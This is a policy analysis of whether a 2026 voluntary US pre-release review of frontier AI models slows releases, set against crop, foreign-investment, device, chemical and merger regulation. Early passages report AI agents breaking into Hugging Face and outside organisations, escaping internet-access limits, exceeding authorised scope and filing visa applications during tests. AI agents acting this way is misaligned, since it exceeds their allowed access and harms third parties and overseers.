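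GPT-6 Astra is the closest thing to an ordinary case under the finished framework. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review "productive", CBS News reports. His comment is much warmer than the company's complaint in June, which may mean that written procedures helped. But Altman has little to gain from criticising the reviewers, because OpenAI will soon submit another model. Neither the review's start date nor its length has been published, so outsiders can't tell whether it added any delay.

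Even with those dates, the effect of the review would be hard to isolate, because OpenAI was slowing its own work at the same time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. For two weeks, it also stopped some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August. OpenAI describes the training pauses in a September post, *Path to Astra*.

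Other companies reported similar decisions. Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

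OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models again in late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The companies attributed these pauses to security or safety, and none blamed the voluntary review. Anyone attributing a late model to the June order first has to account for these pauses. Government may still have had some influence on them, since a company whose agents have just attacked someone else's systems knows that Congress is watching. But fear of a future law is separate from the effect of a 30-day test, and it would remain if Trump withdrew the order.

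### Whether releases slowed

A large slowdown would reduce the number of launches, so the table compares launches from February to May with those from June to September. It covers the three companies that people briefed on the August framework most expected the framework to include, but omits their smaller, cheaper lines, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Flash. The dates come from the companies, press reports and ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models.

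| Developer | February to May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (by May) | GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April, restricted), Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (by 2 June) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June), Opus 5 (by 24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
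| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (by March) | Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September, restricted) |

The companies released eight models before the order and seven after it, counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one. That difference is too small to mean much. Argon is included only because Google announced it on the last day of the period, and a minor update such as Opus 4.8 counts as much as Astra. The list rules out a collapse in releases, but not a delay of two or three weeks to each model.

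Epoch AI's index of model capability shows a similar pattern. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress over those 13 months was slightly faster than usual. Only the last three of those months came after the order, though, and the index is poorly suited to detecting short delays. At either rate, Fable's 19 days offline correspond to less than one point. The index also tracks the best model from any company, so it doesn't show a delay to one developer if a competitor releases an equally good model.

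### Effects that leave no public trace

Developers had probably started work on most of these models before Trump signed the order, since a frontier model takes many months to plan, train and test. If a company decided in June not to begin a project, the missing model might not be noticeable until 2027. Cancelled models are also hard to interpret, because companies drop models for many reasons, including disappointing results. For example, the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* reported that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro.

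Effects on small developers would be even less visible, because a start-up that weakened a model or published its weights to avoid review would have no reason to explain why. Public accounts of the summer concern Anthropic and OpenAI, which could afford lawyers and had direct access to senior officials. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the August briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in.

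The secrecy also hides evidence that might help the scheme's supporters. Since nobody has to disclose participation, a developer could have declined review without suffering for it, which would weaken the claim that refusal is impossible. Officials also haven't published how many flaws defenders fixed because they had early access to GPT-5.6 or Astra, so the benefits can't be compared with the days lost.

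### The September accord and the months that followed

In the autumn, the White House put more emphasis on the companies' own controls. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Duball describes it as a four-point plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

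The one-page accord left the timing open until officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA (2026) reports the dates they set.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

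None of these steps gives the government access to a model before release. But the June order still applies, so the NSA and a private auditor may examine the same model. Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the accord could also affect what is expected of companies that didn't sign it. A small developer might then have to pay for an auditor just to look careful.

The 30-day window does not appear to have changed between October and early December, but a new federal task force could recommend changes. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter lists Sacks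 as an outside participant.

Clayton has so far talked mostly about what happens after something goes wrong. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says the task force is working out how companies should report incidents and is considering making reporting mandatory. His example was a group of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Mandatory reporting would not by itself lengthen the wait before a release. Clayton also said he did not want to hold developers back.

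Some members of Congress want to go further. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would make the NSA's review compulsory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, MeriTalk reports. Developers would need a new review after any substantial modification, which could cover many of the updates that Sacks said the voluntary scheme would exclude. Gottheimer argued on 17 November that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill went to two House committees and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

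California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations on 18 November that would cover more than the weeks before launch. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would have to undergo independent testing against state baseline standards throughout training, development and deployment. California could also order a model shut down immediately in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

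A state law could explicitly give officials the shutdown power that the Commerce Department improvised with export controls in June. During that dispute, Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Newsom's proposals would need legislation, and two years ago he vetoed SB 1047, a weaker version of state oversight.

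## Evidence on deterrence from other rules and industries

Six months of frontier releases is too short a record to show whether review deters development, but reviews in other fields have run for decades. Two are largely voluntary, like review under the June order. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults with developers of genetically engineered crops, and a federal committee reviews foreign investments. Other laws impose a fixed wait on medical devices, new chemicals and large mergers.

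### Genetically engineered crops

A company with a new engineered crop does its own safety assessment and sends the FDA a summary. Officials check for unresolved problems, such as a new toxin or allergen, and work with the company to settle them. The FDA's *Guide On Consultation Procedures* explains that officials look for anything that would call for legal action if the crop went on sale. They don't review all the underlying data. According to the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, the process ends with a letter stating that the agency has no questions about the assessment and that the developer is still legally responsible for the food's safety.

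The scheme is voluntary, but the agency says developers "routinely participate". For *Withering on the Vine* (2005), Gregory Jaffe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, reviewed the public files from the scheme's first decade. He counted 62 crops that completed consultation between 1995 and 2004, and knew of no company that had bypassed it. Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019) reports 184 consultations by April 2019.

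Companies take part mainly because the FDA can act against unsafe food already on sale, so they would rather hear about a problem before farmers have planted the crop. Part of the system is also compulsory. The American Seed Trade Association (2025) advises developers that they need FDA approval if the substance added to the food is not generally recognised as safe.

The FDA's consultation on engineered foods has stayed voluntary for three decades. In January 2001 the agency proposed requiring companies to notify it before marketing these foods, but it never finalised the rule. In its 2024 guidance on genome-edited plants, it again recommended voluntary engagement and added a quicker option, a meeting with officials. This history is evidence against the prediction that a voluntary review will inevitably become mandatory.

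The FDA's crop consultations also show what can happen without a deadline. Jaffe found that consultations took an average of 6.4 months for crops submitted from 1995 to 1999, and 13.9 months for those submitted from 2000 to 2004. Over the same periods, the number of crops completing the process each year fell from 9.4 to 3. The FDA had expected about 20 a year. Reviews should have become quicker, because the queue was shorter and the later crops mostly reused genes that officials had already seen.

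A chilling effect from slower reviews is only one possible cause of the drop, and Jaffe treated both trends as unexplained. The European Union approved no new engineered crops between 1998 and 2004, which made it risky to grow one for export. Companies had also released their most profitable products first.

BIO (2017), the biotechnology industry's trade body, did not complain that developers were deterred. It told the FDA that consultation had worked well and that its members did not find the requests for information "unduly burdensome", though it wanted faster reviews of familiar products. Small developers may fare worse. The Breakthrough Institute's *FDA Under Trump Should Continue Streamlining Regulations for New Plant Varieties* reports that reviews often take more than a year and are hardest on companies with few resources. The institute campaigns for lighter rules, but its figure is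 consistent with Jaffe's.

A compulsory review of some of the same crops is no faster, even though it has a deadline. The Department of Agriculture's regulations allow 180 days to decide on a petition to free a crop from its controls. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *USDA Regulations Stifle Innovation*, the department took an average of 600 days on the 30 petitions it completed between 2015 and 2025, and only one came close to meeting the limit. Officials could miss the deadline because the crop stayed under the controls until they decided.

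Both reviews also spend time on products that need little scrutiny. NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology and national security, says well-understood plants often face unnecessary review, which takes time away from novel ones. It suggests limiting FDA consultation to cases with a plausible food safety risk. Sacks's distinction between step changes and routine updates would similarly narrow the review of AI models.

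### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines whether a foreign purchase or investment threatens national security. Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security departments. Filing is voluntary for most deals. Companies can submit a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. The committee can add a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, another 15 days. If it refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide whether to block it. The longest route takes 120 days.

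CFIUS reviewed or assessed 347 filings in 2025 (207 notices and 140 declarations), according to its annual report. Companies file because the committee can open a case on its own, even after a deal has closed, and the President can order the buyer to sell. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the power to call in a deal never expires. Once the committee clears a deal, the companies get a safe harbour, meaning officials will not reopen the case unless, for example, someone gave them false information.

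A voluntary filing therefore protects the filer from a real government power. Under the June order, a developer that submits a model gets no equivalent promise that officials will leave it alone afterwards, and Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests that they may not.

Unlike the crop scheme, CFIUS review became partly mandatory. The committee dates from 1975, and Congress made some filings compulsory in 2018. The requirement now covers certain investments in companies that make critical technologies, and some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. In 2025, 51 of the 140 declarations were compulsory. The committee doesn't publish the number of compulsory notices, so compulsory filings made up at least 15% of all filings. The fear of a later mandate came true here, although it took more than 40 years and an act of Congress, and most deals stayed outside the mandate.

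In each group of the committee's cases, the typical case used all the time available. The median was 45 days for cases that ended in the first 45-day stage, 91 days for those that went to investigation, and 30 days for declarations. This suggests that officials tend to use the full time allowed, so a developer planning around the June order's window of "up to 30 days" can probably expect the review to take 30.

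The wait can be longer than these medians. Companies usually send a draft notice first, and the committee took an average of about five working days to comment on it and another three to accept the final version. Companies also withdrew 61 of the 207 notices and refiled 51 of them, which resets the deadlines. A deal refiled near the end of its investigation could spend almost 180 days under review even if every deadline was met.

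The clock also stops during a government shutdown, and the published medians exclude those days. The shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 could have extended a 30-day assessment to more than 70 days. An AI developer would want its access agreement to specify how a shutdown affects the 90-day window.

None of this measures deterrence, since an investor who gives up before filing leaves no record. The number of notices rose from 172 in 2016 to 286 in 2022 and fell to 207 in 2025, but interest rates, trade disputes and the new short declaration all affected filings. CFIUS warns against inferring trends from its yearly figures.

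The report is still a useful model for the yearly figures De Mooy wants on AI reviews. The committee must by law keep filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed, but every year it publishes the number of cases, their median length and their outcomes. Because the agencies would review only a few AI models each year, they would have to combine figures to avoid identifying a developer.

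### Fixed waits for devices, chemicals and mergers

Section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of many medical devices to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling them. The agency then decides whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning roughly that it has the same use and is as safe and effective. The maker must wait for an order from the FDA before selling the device, even if that takes longer than 90 days.

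The FDA aims to decide 95% of these cases within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. For applications filed since October 2024, the agency and industry share a goal of 112 calendar days on average. In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young firms, the reported delay from this route averaged ten months, more than three times the nominal 90 days. The firms were describing their own troubles with a regulator, and those with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to reply.

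The Toxic Substances Control Act also sets a 90-day review period before a company can start making a new chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can extend it to 180 days. Since 2016, the company has had to wait for the agency to decide on the chemical's risks. If the EPA is late, it must refund the fee, but the company still can't begin production. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days.

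Before 1990 a device maker could in principle start selling after 90 days if the FDA had not objected, and before 2016 a chemical company could start production once the EPA's review period ended. Congress then required a positive decision from both agencies. These changes are better precedents for Sacks's worry than the original notice rules, because the number of days stayed the same while the notice requirement became something close to a licence. For a designer who wants to prevent that, keeping the right to release when the window expires matters at least as much as the window's length.

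Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. If officials need more information, they issue a "second request", which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies comply. The companies may then complete the deal unless the government persuades a court to stop it, which has been the default since the act passed.

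Officials issue a second request in only about 1% to 4% of reported deals, so the great majority finish within the first 30 days. Deals that receive one often spend most of a year under investigation, partly because collecting the documents takes months. An AI review could easily split the same way, with quick decisions for most models and open-ended talks about the few that alarm the testers.

The merger rules also provide evidence of the kind of deterrence that supporters of review want. In 2001 the minimum size for notification rose from $15 million to $50 million, which exempted many smaller deals. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) compared the newly exempt deals with those that still required notice. Mergers between direct competitors increased only among the exempt deals. This suggests that the notification requirement had discouraged some mergers that officials might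 have challenged, even though officials rarely challenged the mergers they reviewed.

Comparing the number of notices before and after the 2016 change to the chemical rules would not isolate the effect on innovation of losing automatic release. The same law tightened the safety assessment, and in 2018 the EPA raised the standard fee from $2,500 to $16,000. Any of these changes could have caused a fall in notices. A fall would also include chemicals that companies dropped because they were dangerous.

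### The 90-day deadline for fixing software flaws

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown software flaws, gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker releases a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Other groups use different periods, such as the 45 days set by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Public accounts of the May draft do not link its 90-day window to the 90-day deadline in software security.

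A researcher's deadline also differs from the review period because it puts pressure on the company that has to fix the flaw and doesn't delay any product's release. When the deadline expires, the researcher publishes the information whether or not the company is ready. In 2022 Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Better engineering may explain part of the improvement, but the threat of publication gives makers a strong reason to hurry. Government testers would face similar pressure if models could be released by default when the review period ended.

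The custom matters more directly once testers start finding flaws. Suppose they use a covered model to find a flaw in a piece of software on day 10 of a 30-day window and tell the software's maker the same day. A 90-day deadline gives the maker until day 100 to fix it. If trusted partners get the model on day 30 and the public gets it on day 60, attackers could use it to find the same flaw 40 days before the repair is due. Officials and developers would need a longer partner period or a shorter deadline for flaws that the model finds easily.

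### Studies of medical devices

The best measurements of regulatory delay come from medical devices, because the FDA keeps dated records of thousands of products. High-risk devices, such as many implants, need full approval based on clinical evidence, a far more demanding process than a 510(k) notice. The economist Ariel Dora Stern studied whether the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA waits longer than the companies that follow.

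Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first entrants with a new type of medical device spent 34% longer in approval than later entrants, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies approval times of about 28 months for the first entrants and 21 for later ones. She estimated the cost of the extra wait at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

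Small companies seem to have responded by letting others go first. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of her research, firms short of money were 25% to 52% less common among first entrants than among followers. This fits the idea that a long wait deters weaker companies, though small firms may also avoid going first because clinical trials are expensive. The difference doesn't show that fewer devices reached patients, because a richer company may have developed the same device.

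Stern argues that first entrants waited longer largely because neither they nor FDA officials knew what evidence would be enough. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device, by about 40% in a 2014 version of the study. A developer with the first model above the NSA's secret threshold is in much the same position, and publishing what reviewers look for might save it more time than shortening the window.

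A second study, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), examines FDA decisions that moved whole types of device into a less regulated class. Rogers compared the change in patents and new products for those types with the change for similar types whose class stayed the same. If both groups were following the same trend beforehand, as his data suggest, the difference afterwards measures the effect of relaxing the rules.

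| Change in the rules | Effect on patents | Effect on new companies |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval replaced by a 510(k) notice | At least 140% more, and over 300% more in some comparisons | 600% more, from a base of 0.1 a year |
| 510(k) requirements lifted | 62% more, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison | 72% more |

Full approval clearly held back innovation in these devices, especially among small and inexperienced firms. But this result is based on 12 types of device, and the 600% rise was from one new company every ten years to about seven. Full approval also costs an average of $75 million, according to the 2010 survey, so companies avoided an expensive clinical programme as well as a wait.

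Lifting the 510(k) requirements is the closer comparison with an AI review window, and its effect on patents is much less certain. Even the 510(k) route costs an average of $24 million in the survey and ends in a decision by the agency. If removing those requirements had only a modest effect on invention, a 30-day test with no veto is unlikely to have a large one, at least for companies that can afford to take part. The rise in new companies suggests that a review may deter those that can't.

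Rogers also found that serious injuries and other severe events became less common after the FDA lifted the 510(k) requirements. He argues that clearance had given manufacturers a defence in court, and that without it, large companies took more care because they had the most to lose from a lawsuit. Developers who want participation in AI review to protect them from liability are asking for the same kind of defence, which could make them less careful.

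More testing can still be worthwhile when it slows access. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared medical devices in the European Union with those in the United States, where makers had to do more testing before sale. The extra testing delayed devices and raised costs, but doctors and patients learned which ones worked. In their model, the American rules were indistinguishable from the best possible balance between faster access and better information. That benefit depends on buyers seeing the test results, and customers of a privately reviewed AI model do not see them.

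Evidence from Europe's device rules is newer and weaker. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that until recently the claim that delay reduces innovation in Europe rested largely on companies' own reports. It describes a new economic model in which three extra years of patent-like protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort by about 13%. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how companies behave, whereas Rogers observed their actual behavior.

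### AI models delayed in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared each model's release in the EU and UK with its release in the United States. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

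The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each case, and tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation. The 68 appear to count the EU and UK separately, because 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about that number. If so, regulation was the main cause of a delay or a missing release in roughly 7% of the 750 combinations of model and market. The work did not go through formal peer review, and a company has some reason to publicly blame a regulator when its product isn't ready.

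These figures do not measure the effect of a review window. The main obstacle was data protection law, particularly its rules on training models with personal data, and that law doesn't require developers to submit a model for review and wait. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

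The study does show that legal uncertainty can keep a finished model out of a market. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU but 15% in the UK, where data protection law is broadly similar. GovAI suggests EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Delays became rarer over time, possibly because the rules became clearer. The companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the first five months of 2026.

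The delays also rarely affected the best models. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the leading model, but European developers could use it through the programming interface on the same day as Americans. This fits the earlier point about marginal projects, since a company has the strongest reason to complete the legal work for its flagship model.

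Even a withheld release doesn't show that the rules deterred development, because the developer had already built the model and was selling it in the United States. Europeans lost access, while the company lost only part of its market. A review in the United States, where the companies in the study are based, might affect their decisions more because they can't stay out of their largest market. It could also be easier to bear, because it could apply to all the leading American developers at once.

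### How close the comparisons are

The older regimes differ from AI review most in how long their products stay valuable and in who else has to wait. The yearly case figures are approximate, except the one for CFIUS.

| Regime | Commercial life of the product | Cases a year | Do rivals also wait? | Can officials refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered crops | Years | 3 to 9 in the first decade | Yes, in practice | No, but they can act against unsafe food |
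| Foreign investment | Years of ownership | 347 in 2025 | American buyers don't | The President can |
| Devices under 510(k) | Years | 3,000 | Yes, for the same type of device | Yes |
| New chemicals | Often decades | A few hundred | Makers of existing chemicals don't | Yes |
| Large mergers | Permanent | 2,000 | Yes, above the size threshold | Only through a court |
| June order | Months | At most about 24 | Only those that are covered and take part | No |

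A delay of a given length matters more in AI because products stay ahead for less time. The Smith School account puts Stern's 7.2-month delay at 16% to 21% of the time that the first device can expect to have the market to itself, which implies that this period lasts three to four years. A leading AI model typically stays in front for seven weeks, and the same share of that time would be only eight to ten days. Results from devices and crops therefore can't show that a month's delay is harmless in AI, although the comparison applies only to days that a review actually adds before release.

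The small number of AI models, by contrast, favors faster review. The FDA and the EPA handle hundreds or thousands of files, and much of the wait comes from queues and requests for missing information. The NSA might see fewer than ten models a year and could assign a team to each. Low numbers do not guarantee speed, however, since the crop scheme's reviews slowed when it had only three products a year to clear.

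Foreign investment review is the closest comparison for how a delay can put a developer at a disadvantage to its rivals. A foreign buyer bidding against an American one has to warn the seller that officials may take months, while the American can close at once. The seller may then prefer the American even at a slightly lower price. An AI developer under review faces the same disadvantage if a competitor declines the review or publishes its model's weights. The crop scheme is a weaker comparison because nearly all crop developers take part, so the wait has little effect on competition between them.

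The signs of deterrence are strongest in regimes where the government has a veto, such as full approval for devices, but those regimes also require the most evidence and money. Their results can't be transferred to a scheme in which the government only asks for access. Those results would become much more relevant if Congress made the NSA's review binding, as the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would.
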